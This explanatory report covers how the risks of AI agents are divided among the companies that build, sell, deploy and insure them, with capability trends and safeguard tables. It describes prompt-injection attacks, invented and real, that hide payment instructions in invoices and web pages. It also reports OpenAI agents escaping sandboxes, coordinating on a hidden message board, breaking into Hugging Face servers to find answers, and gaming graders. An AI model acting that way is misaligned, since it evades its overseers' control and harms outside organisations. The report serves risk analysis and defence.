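# Sharing the risks of AI agents among developers, vendors, deployers and insurers

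## AI agents, the companies behind them and the kinds of risk they can share

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and taking actions, with limited human supervision. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork. Few of them build an agent from scratch. One company trains the underlying model, and another turns it into a product, often with tools and computing power from others. The business using the agent connects it to its own accounts and data. A mistake by any of these companies can cause harm, and so can the way their components work together. The people harmed may have had no part in building or using the agent. Arrangements for sharing the risks of agents determine who works to prevent such harm, who has to warn whom, and who pays afterwards.

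### What makes a system an agent

"AI agent" has no consensus definition, but agents usually plan, decide and act over several steps towards a goal that a user sets, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, use a stricter definition, under which an agent must run in a loop. In this loop, a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, writes a plan. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the next step into an action, such as opening a file or calling a payment service, and feeds the result back to the model, which revises the plan. Saying that an agent "plans" or "decides" is shorthand for saying that the model produces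 output that would count as planning or deciding if a person had written it.

A chatbot only produces text, so if it gets a bank account number wrong, no money moves until someone enters that number on the bank's website. An agent that holds the login can make the transfer itself. The user sets the goal and the agent works out how to reach it, a split that *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes as goal autonomy versus solution autonomy. The agent may choose a method the user did not expect.

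*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a harmless case from 2025, in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The agent found suppliers and adjusted its stock to what the staff wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. An improved version, installed at the Wall Street Journal, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A chatbot with the same weaknesses would only have given bad advice about pricing, because it could not have made the sales itself.

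How much harm an agent can do depends largely on its action-space and its autonomy, which IMDA treats as separate settings. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, as determined by its tools and permissions. An agent that can only read a database is safer than one that can also change it, and an agent that operates a whole computer, clicking and typing as a person would, can reach far more than either. Autonomy is how far the agent proceeds on its own. A person may approve every action, approve only payments above a set amount, or review nothing until an audit afterwards.

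An AI agent's permissions directly determine the level of risk it can introduce, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber-security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, found in mid-2026 that most deployments were still fairly cautious. These were internal assistants whose output a person or an automatic test can check, and customer-facing agents with a narrow job and strict limits.

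### The companies behind an agent

An agent's value chain consists of all the companies whose work goes into it. The model developer trains the general-purpose model the agent runs on. The agent vendor builds that model into a product; in the EU AI Act, Europe's general law on AI, the vendor is the "provider" of an AI system. Tool providers supply the services an agent uses, such as a search engine or a link to a bank, and cloud providers supply the computers. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and gives it access to accounts, data and tools. Users, often the deployer's own staff, give the agent its tasks and answer its requests for approval. Outsiders are people or organisations that the agent can harm and that have no contract with the companies behind it. Usage varies in the literature. For example, Reed and colleagues call the agent vendor the "deployer" and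 the deployer the "user".

| Role | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model did in tests; if it hosts the model, the text that goes in and out, and the account behind each call | The model itself, for many customers at once; who has access to it |
| Agent vendor | The agent's design and its own test results; customers' logs, if it hosts the product | The agent's standing instructions, its model and tools, the approval steps on offer |
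| Tool or cloud provider | Traffic to its own service | The security and limits of that service |
| Deployer | What the agent is for, which accounts and data it can reach, what a failure would cost | Permissions, spending limits, when a person must approve, whether to use the agent at all |
| User | What the screen shows | Tasks and approvals |
| Outsider | The harm | Very little |

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) is about the distance between the top and bottom rows. The company that hosts the model logs the time and account of each call but cannot see what the agent then does in the world. The victim sees what the agent did but cannot tell which model was behind it, let alone which account. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from the closed environment in which the company was evaluating it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models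 for other developers. Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and began to reconstruct it. OpenAI separately noticed something wrong in its evaluation. It became clear whose agent it was only when the two investigations connected. Hugging Face had people who could investigate the attack, which most outsiders lack.

Deployers are in a somewhat better position. They know how they will use an agent but may know little about its weaknesses, and Reed and colleagues give three explanations. Companies further up the chain may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial reasons. They may also be unaware that they have created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when the parts are combined, so that no company had anything to report beforehand. This last possibility is a problem for any scheme that relies on disclosure. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that a developer cannot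 fully anticipate risks that depend on a particular set of tools in a particular workplace.

Tool providers are easy to overlook. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker breaks into a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and gains all of the agent's permissions, including changing contracts and approving payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step. Yet the makers of such tools fall outside the EU AI Act's main categories, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, so mostly contracts govern them.

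One company can fill several of these roles. Tencent, the Chinese technology group, trains AI models, its cloud arm built a coding agent called CodeBuddy, and its engineers use that agent. PwC Singapore is both vendor and deployer of a system of agents it built to draft sections of its internal reports. It divided responsibility for the system among its own teams. One team owns the use case, another advises on risk, a third builds and monitors the system, and the staff who use the drafts check them. IMDA describes both cases. OpenAI was also running its own agent on its own model when that agent reached Hugging Face, so there was no chain of suppliers to argue over once the connection was made.

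According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), the developer and deployer of a single-purpose AI system typically work closely and often create it together, so both can foresee what might go wrong. General-purpose models let each company specialise, but they also spread control across companies and make it less clear who is responsible.

### A forged invoice

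In an invented example, a manufacturing firm, the deployer, uses an agent to pay its bills. The firm bought the agent from a vendor, which had built it on a developer's model. The agent opens invoices as they arrive by email, compares them with the firm's records and pays them from the firm's bank account. The firm does not require a person to approve payments to suppliers it already knows.

One day a forged invoice arrives that seems to come from one of those suppliers. It contains white text on a white background, which a person would not notice but the agent reads. According to this text, the supplier has changed banks, and the agent should pay 200,000 dollars into the new account and reply with the old account details for confirmation. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent follows them. The agent pays the impostor and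 sends over the supplier's bank details.

The supplier is the outsider. Its contract to sell goods to the deployer has nothing to do with the agent, and the supplier has never dealt with the vendor or the developer. A criminal now has the supplier's bank details and can use them to pose as the supplier to its other customers.

Attacks of this kind exist on a much smaller scale. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two real campaigns, found by the security firm Zscaler, that planted hidden instructions for agents on websites. One site posed as software documentation and told agents, in text human visitors would not see, to buy a 3-dollar licence key. Zscaler then ran its own agent against the site with 26 different models, and the agent made the payment with four of them, two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini.

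It is less certain whether anyone has lost money this way. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none matched the amount the site requested. Zscaler suspects that the attackers ask for a few dollars at a time to stay within agents' spending limits. A demand for 200,000 dollars would succeed only against a deployer with very loose limits, like the firm in the example.

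Forged invoices are an old trick, and people fall for them too. PYMNTS's *Accounts Payable Fraud in the Age of AI*, a survey of 150 American finance executives produced with the payments company Bottomline, identifies fake supplier requests as a common start to payment fraud. Only 12 percent of the executives strongly agreed that their approval controls keep up with the speed and volume of payments. An agent can also be fooled in a new way, by text that a clerk would never have seen, and its use involves two more companies whose decisions helped make the payment possible.

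### Three meanings of sharing risk

"Sharing the risk" of the invoice agent could mean dividing the work of preventing harm, with each company in charge of certain safeguards (technical or organisational measures that make harm less likely or less severe). It could also mean dividing duties to inform. The developer would tell the vendor what the model gets wrong, the vendor would tell the deployer what the agent should not do, and the deployer would report failures back. Or it could mean dividing the loss after harm occurs, through contracts, insurance or liability (a legal duty to compensate for harm or face a penalty for it).

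These can fall on different parties, although people often confuse them. Suppose the vendor could most easily have stopped the agent from treating text in an invoice as an instruction. The developer may hold the test results that show how often its model follows hidden text, in which case only the developer can share them. The 200,000 dollars left the deployer's account, so the deployer bears the loss unless a contract or law shifts it. If the deployer has insurance that covers the payment, part of the loss passes to an insurer that neither built nor ran the agent. The impostor owes the money back, but someone has to find the impostor to recover it.

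The three kinds of sharing also affect risk differently. Dividing the work directly lowers the chance of harm. Sharing information lowers that chance only if the recipient can act on the information. Dividing the loss shifts money between the parties, and it prevents harm only to the extent that the prospect of paying changes what someone does beforehand.

Under IMDA's advice, a deployer remains accountable for what its agents do, although it has to rely on other companies for much of the information and some of the technical control. IMDA advises deployers to ask outside suppliers to disclose what their agents can do and how they handle data, look for security features such as logs of the agent's actions, and set out each party's obligations in the contract. Where gaps remain, the deployer should reconsider whether the deployment is worth the risk, or narrow the agent's access.

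Reed and colleagues object to placing the full burden of regulation on any single party, because that party would then answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. For regulated businesses such as banks, they would keep the business that uses the AI primarily responsible, but also consider what each of the other parties contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This is fairer but harder to apply. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* accepts that oversight can work as long as someone is liable in the end, and attributes the problem with general-purpose AI to the cost of establishing who is liable. A rule that the deployer always pays would at least be cheap to apply. The manufacturing firm would have a reason to have a person check large payments, even if nobody there understands language models, but the developer would have no reason to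 fix the model.

Which of these companies could have prevented the payment to the impostor, and which knew enough to do so? Who pays for the 200,000 dollars and for whatever the supplier loses now that a criminal has its bank details?

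## The evidence that agents are improving faster than the management of their risks

Testing whether AI agents are improving faster than the management of their risks requires measuring how fast agents improve and how fast companies get better at managing the risks. Risk management here means identifying possible harms, estimating them, reducing them and monitoring whether the safeguards work. Researchers have tracked agents' improvement for several years, but most of the evidence on companies' risk management describes a single point in time.

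Measures of agents' abilities and of risk management also use different units. Suppose agents can finish tasks twice as long as they could a year ago, while the share of firms with rules for using agents has risen from 20 to 30 percent. Asking which number grew more makes little sense. The delay between agents gaining a dangerous ability and companies having a safeguard that works against it would be easier to interpret. Risk management falls behind if that delay grows, or if it stays the same while agents gain more and more ability during it.

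### The length of task an agent can complete

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on the time a human expert needs for each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, and its 80 percent time horizon as the shorter length at which it is expected to succeed four times in five. These horizons do not measure how long an agent can run on its own, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

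METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber-security. For most of them it pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent gets six attempts at each task. METR then fits an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

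where t is the time the task takes an expert, h is the 50 percent time horizon and b sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half. With a large b, the agent goes abruptly from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing as tasks get longer. With a small b, it fails now and then even on short tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added to its list in August 2025, has a 50 percent time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, added in February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, though METR first estimated 14.5 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable because it has too few tasks that the newest models cannot do.

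METR (2026) estimated that the 50 percent time horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, but every 130.8 days since 2023. Metavert reports a later fit that gives 129 days for the period since 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. At that rate, the time horizon would grow about sevenfold in a year, with a range of about fivefold to elevenfold across the confidence interval.

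These tasks are tidier than most work because they are self-contained and a computer can check the result. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when someone judges the work as a whole. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points. So an agent with a 12-hour horizon in software might have a much shorter one for reconciling a manufacturer's invoices. Metavert notes that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the runs that had counted as successes to be illegitimate, because the agent had found a way to get the score without doing the work.

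Progress may have sped up further. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding, that scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the change. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considered that figure very uncertain.

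METR's overall estimate that the pace doubled on well-specified tasks is also uncertain, and Infobae gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on other tasks. The baseline years may also have been unusually slow. The most dramatic number in METR's report, to which METR gave little weight, is the staff's estimate in informal polls that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive.

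Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to speed up. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is some evidence for them, because a company that has called for slower progress has no obvious reason to exaggerate its own speed. If the estimate is right, safeguards that only just kept pace with Anthropic's models in 2025 would have had to develop twice as fast in 2026.

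### Reliability

A deployer cares more about how often an agent fails at its assigned task than about the hardest task it can sometimes do. A firm would not let an agent pay its bills if one payment in five went wrong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, argues that reliability is improving more slowly than capability. Reliability here means consistency (getting the same result when repeating a task), robustness (coping with small changes in conditions) and predictability (failing in foreseeable ways). The report accepts that agents have also become more accurate, and that scores on tests of honesty and harmlessness have risen. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the insurance market the report recommends, though his co-authors come from universities,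 insurers and AI companies.

METR finds that agents' time horizons at 50 and 80 percent success follow very similar trends. The length of tasks that agents can complete reliably is therefore growing at about the same rate as the length they can complete half the time, at least on METR's tasks, but it is much shorter. Metavert gives estimates of 16 hours or more at 50 percent and only 3 to 4 hours at 80 percent.

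The formula shows how large the gap becomes at the success rates a business would want. Solving it for t gives the task length at which an agent succeeds with probability p:

t = h × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/b)

If the 50 percent horizon is 16 hours and the 80 percent horizon is 4 hours, b equals 1. At a success rate of 99 percent, t is 16 hours divided by 99, or just under ten minutes. If the horizon doubles every 129 days, agents would need about two years and four months to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 99 times in 100. This is only an extrapolation. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. However, METR expects 99 percent horizons to follow a similar trend.

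METR's data support the worry that an agent can look ready for a job long before it is. A deployer who adopts an agent after an impressive demonstration may be two years early. The data do not support the claim that reliability is growing more slowly.

METR's measure does not fully capture consistency either. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A deployer can learn not to give an agent tasks it always fails, but tasks it fails only sometimes are harder to manage because one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. The measure also counts all failures equally, whether the agent stops and asks for help or sends 200,000 dollars to an impostor.

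### What companies disclose about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) is the most detailed record of what companies say about managing these risks. It covers 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates, that were widely used, general-purpose and publicly available at the end of 2025. They include ChatGPT Agent, the Perplexity Comet browser and Microsoft Copilot Studio. The index has 45 fields for each agent, including who is accountable for it, when it asks for approval, whether it has an emergency stop and how the company tested its safety.

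Seven researchers divided the fields by expertise, each covering the same kinds of field across the agents, and at least one other researcher reviewed every entry. They disagreed on 37 of the 1,350 entries and settled those by discussion. The companies then had four weeks to correct the results, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 fields related to safety. These made up well over half of the 227 empty fields, although safety accounted for less than a fifth of all 1,350 fields. Only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. Companies were evidently more willing to describe what their agents do than what could go wrong.

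The Index measures disclosure rather than practice, so an empty field does not prove that a company did nothing. Staufer and colleagues reviewed documents, websites and demonstrations, and did not test how the agents behaved. They recorded "None found" where they saw no information and "None" where they could confirm that a feature was absent. A company may run careful tests but keep the results private to avoid helping attackers or competitors, while another may publish a reassuring document and do little else.

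Missing information is harder to interpret when different companies build the model and the agent. Nearly all of the 30 agents run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, and the researchers left out information about the underlying model. Suppose a vendor builds an agent on Claude and publishes no safety tests of its own. Anthropic may have tested the model thoroughly, but not with this vendor's tools and instructions. The vendor might have tested that combination privately, or each company might be relying on the other to do it. A deployer can't tell which from the public documents.

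The Index also cannot show a trend, because its 2024 predecessor covered more systems in less depth and used different fields. Both editions found little disclosure about safety, but their results cannot be compared to measure change. Of the 30 agents in the Index, 24 were released or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025, so some of their documentation may have been late. Assessing the same kinds of agent on the same 45 fields again would show whether that documentation was later published.

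Surveys of deployers have a similar limitation. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which only one in five businesses reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey of 1,993 companies by the consulting firm McKinsey, in which 62 percent of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. These figures can't be combined to estimate how many companies use agents without proper governance, because the surveys asked different people different questions. A company trying out an agent on invented data also may not need a mature governance model.

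Firms also rated themselves, and one that has barely thought about agents may rate its rules more highly than one that has studied agents closely and knows what is missing. The answers would also leave out some risk management, such as a decision to delay adoption. In another survey that Trout and colleagues cite, about 60 percent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions. Waiting is a good safeguard for a firm that does not know how to supervise an agent, and it fits the caution that Reid and colleagues found in most deployments. The one-in-five figure therefore probably exaggerates the danger from current deployments, though it would become more worrying if competition pushed the other firms to stop waiting.

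### How OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows risk management failing at a company with far more expertise than most deployers. To measure its models' full ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software, OpenAI switched off some of the usual safeguards and ran the models as agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments that should have kept them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

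The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck on such tasks rarely gave up, and many looked for the answers elsewhere. They got onto the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find solutions. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes shared an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Many already had the required answer, but they had read online that the grader would also check how they had obtained it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

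The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They took login credentials and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also used a storage account belonging to a customer of a company that OpenAI does not name, and took over an application run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. The Record, a cyber-security news site, reported that Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. Tampering could have spread the harm to the many developers who download them.

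The dates in OpenAI's report show who knew about the agents' behaviour, and when.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet | An internal team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual network activity | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Agents overload an internal service; OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing | JFrog, which makes the software, hears of the weakness on 6 July |
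| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data | Hugging Face, which does not yet know who the attacker was |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack | Hugging Face, on 20 July |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | The public |

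Almost eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the behaviour and OpenAI telling Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on, and OpenAI accepts that some should have led to an earlier response. One team had seen the messages and the internet access in May, but the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Their repairs happened to erase it, and they let testing resume. By 8 July agents had built another and were back on the internet.

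OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and used it on many training runs, but not on these tests. When OpenAI later ran its monitoring system on records of the incident, it found that the system would have sent an alert more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This result may overstate how well the monitoring would have worked at the time, because OpenAI used the system it had in August, after weeks of studying the attack. Even so, the failure seems to have been mainly in applying known safeguards and passing warnings to people who could act on them, so faster safety research would not necessarily have prevented it.

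Hugging Face's investigators tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. The models' safety filters, which are meant to prevent misuse, slowed the investigators down by blocking the malicious code they needed to study, so they switched to an open model that they could run themselves. According to The Record, they complained that no usage policy had restrained the attacker.

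OpenAI had switched off safeguards on purpose, and the main model was not a product, so the breach is weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do something similar. It is better evidence about supervision, because OpenAI took weeks to recognise a dangerous ability in a test it had designed to find such abilities.

### Whether practice is catching up

OpenAI responded by isolating the research model and postponing some training. It also required its reasoning monitor for all training and testing in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and set clearer rules about who may stop a test. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI published these changes on 26 August.

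One week later another OpenAI model, an internal research model, reached the internet by taking advantage of a misconfiguration, according to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model had contacted another company's chatbot, and that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in late September. After July OpenAI had removed many of the connections between its training systems and the internet but kept some for purposes such as record-keeping. It now had its own agents attack the remaining connections, and they found weaknesses in almost all of them. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, having decided to run it without live internet access.

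This is one rough measure of the delay between a dangerous ability and a working safeguard. Agents first got onto the internet in late May, and OpenAI closed off frontier training about four months later. On METR's trend, the 50 percent time horizon doubles in about the same time. One case cannot show whether such delays are getting longer, but it does show that OpenAI's first repairs were inadequate and that the company discovered this only after a second escape.

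By November the measures were more systematic. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI now monitors frontier models in most settings, including whenever its staff use them with tools. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the training environment.

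*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI uses to halt research jobs. Each job receives an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that number is still authorised. If a monitor orders a stop, Control Room refuses all further requests from the job, and the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all requests are refused by default. The design is sensible because it does not depend on each researcher's code, but the 35 seconds start only when someone or something has decided to stop the job, and in the Hugging Face case that decision took weeks.

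OpenAI has also agreed to let four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, examine its models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will have access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Their findings could provide evidence about what a company does as well as what it publishes, which the AI Agent Index cannot. Until they report, most of the evidence that OpenAI has improved comes from OpenAI itself.

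A company can also narrow the gap by slowing down. OpenAI says it has paused training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. METR nevertheless found Anthropic moving at about twice its earlier pace in October. A few pauses may therefore make little difference to the trend.

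Other incidents have come to light since July. According to EdexLive, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions against outside organisations, including some US government websites. California's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI, counts 80 incidents at that company alone. The growing number of cases partly reflects greater openness, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that risk management is falling behind. ITPro describes a wave of admissions after the Hugging Face breach, and companies that had kept quiet about similar incidents before would have seemed safer than they were.

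Incidents also rise because people use agents more. Business spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues. If incidents had tripled over that year, there would have been fewer of them for each dollar spent. The ratio of incidents to usage is therefore better than a plain count for judging whether agents are becoming safer. But it is a poor measure of total harm, which would still have tripled. Outsiders would have suffered part of that harm without gaining anything from the extra use.

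The ratio would also not show whether the worst cases are becoming more severe. Trout and colleagues think they are, and contrast chatbots that invented refund policies in 2022 with lawsuits over deaths in 2025 and 2026. Two groups of striking cases cannot establish a trend, and the refund cases involved chatbots rather than agents. The Hugging Face breach supports their view better because the agents carried out the attack themselves.

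Developers have made most of the progress since July, and it does not automatically reach the companies that build on or use their models. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model would attack surrounding computer systems during the same kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and harness. A vendor that builds an agent on the same model writes its own instructions and often its own harness, so whether its customers get the same protection depends on what the vendor builds.

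## Dividing the work of preventing harm

A vendor that writes its own harness takes over part of the work of making an agent safe, possibly without anyone having decided that it should. The agent would be slow and expensive if the developer, the vendor and the deployer all added every safeguard they could, but it might have no safeguards if each assumed that another had added them.

### The best-placed party

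The main rule proposed for dividing this work gives each task to the company best placed to do it. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to the whole value chain. These voluntary guidelines from the University of California, Berkeley, adapt the AI risk framework of NIST, America's standards institute, to general-purpose models. They make developers responsible for tasks for which they have "information, capability, or opportunity to develop capability sufficient for constructive action", or for which their means are "substantially greater than others in the value chain". The same criteria apply to companies that build on the model or deploy it.

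Under this wording, two companies can be responsible for the same task if each can do something useful about it, which leaves them to decide who acts. The wording also counts the opportunity to develop a capability, so a company cannot avoid responsibility for a task by never learning how to do it.

Developers' tasks include running tests that require direct access to the model or its training data, and taking precautions against misuse they can foresee. Vendors and deployers have to work out what could go wrong in their own setting, ask the developer for information they lack, and report serious faults back. If a vendor substantially changes the model by training it further on its own data (fine-tuning), Barrett and colleagues advise the vendor to consider following the developer's guidance too, because a fine-tuned model often has abilities the original lacked.

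Law and economics has had a similar idea for more than fifty years, the "cheapest cost avoider", meaning the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. Economists who study accident law aim for the lowest total of accident losses and prevention costs rather than the fewest possible accidents, since preventing the last few may cost more than the harm they do.

Courts can pursue that aim with the Learned Hand test, named after an American judge, which asks whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) proposes an alternative in which the court asks only which party was in the best position to weigh precautions against expected harm and act on the result, and makes that party pay. The judge would not have to know which precaution was right, which helps when few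 judges understand the technology involved.

The legal approach determines who pays for harm and relies on the prospect of paying to encourage precautions. The Berkeley profile assigns the precautions directly but sets no penalty, so a developer that ignores it loses nothing unless a law, contract or customer requires compliance.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) gives an early version of this reasoning for agents. In its example, a user outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the vendor could have made the agent ask before buying anything, the user could have declined to let it spend money, and the airline could have required a person's consent. Each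 can blame the others, and the blame may fall on someone who could not reasonably have prevented the purchase.

Shavit and colleagues want the industry to agree on baseline practices, so that people can tell who fell short after an agent causes harm. They suggest seven, from checking that an agent suits its task to making sure that its user can switch it off, but leave open many questions about who should do what. They also expect the division of responsibility to vary with the setting. A hospital doctor who uses an agent to help with diagnoses may bear more of the responsibility, whereas a company may bear more if it sells the same agent to the public as an app.

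### Ten safeguards and who can apply them

Researchers, AI companies and government bodies divided the work in more detail at an international exchange on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026. They set out ten principles for managing the risks of agents and listed what each kind of company should contribute. They noted that some principles are better established than others but did not grade them. The ratings below are therefore this report's judgement, based on how widely companies already offer each safeguard and which problems remain unsolved.

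| Principle | What the safeguard does | Who can apply it | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Gives the agent only the access its current task needs | Vendor builds the checks; deployer sets permissions; cloud provider isolates the agent | High; adapted from ordinary computer security |
| Traceable identity | Shows which agent acted, for whom and with what authority | Vendor builds the credentials; deployer manages them; cloud provider stops their use elsewhere; developer documents the model | Fairly high; large cloud providers offer it |
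| Auditability | Keeps tamper-evident records of what the agent did | Vendor builds the logs; deployer protects and monitors them | Fairly high within one company, lower across several |
| Validated deployment | Tests the agent against criteria that match its autonomy and setting | Vendor builds the tests; deployer sets the criteria; outside evaluators check the results | Medium; test methods are still developing |
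| Adversarial resilience | Helps the agent resist attacks, and helps people detect and recover from them | Developer tests the model, vendor the agent, deployer its own connections to tools | Medium to low; new attacks can defeat tested defences |
| Multi-agent stability | Stops errors from spreading and growing among agents | Vendor sets rules for delegation; deployer tests the agents together | Low |
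| Runtime assurance | Checks that the agent still behaves as it did when approved | Vendor protects its memory; deployer sets the thresholds for stepping in; cloud provider separates sessions | Medium |
| Interruptibility | Lets people pause, redirect or stop the agent and reverse its actions | Vendor builds the controls; deployer decides when to use them; whoever runs the computing environment reverses the effects | Fairly high for stopping, low for reversing |
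| Legibility | Makes the agent's reasons understandable | Vendor builds the explanations; deployer chooses which decisions to flag | Low; explanations can be inaccurate |
| Human oversight | Requires a person's decision at set points | Vendor builds the approval steps; deployer chooses which actions need them | High availability, uncertain effectiveness |

Following each principle takes more than one company. Most often the vendor builds a control and the deployer decides how strictly to set it, so careless settings can make a good control ineffective. Model developers appear in only two rows, which understates their role, because the principles cover risks specific to agents and mostly leave out those that an agent inherits from its model.

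Least privilege, which does not depend on the model behaving well, would have been the simplest protection in the invoice example. If the manufacturing firm's agent had been able to pay only into accounts an employee had already entered, it could not have sent money to the impostor, however it interpreted the white text.

Agents that write and run code need stronger isolation. Anthropic restricts both the files and the network connections that its coding agent can reach, because an attacker who hijacked the agent could use file access to get around network limits, or network access to get around file limits. OpenAI's Codex agents have no network access by default. These protections weaken if deployers run an agent on their own computers with broad permissions. Huawei's cloud business warns that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, runs directly on the host machine with the user's permissions.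 An attacker who takes over the agent then controls the whole machine.

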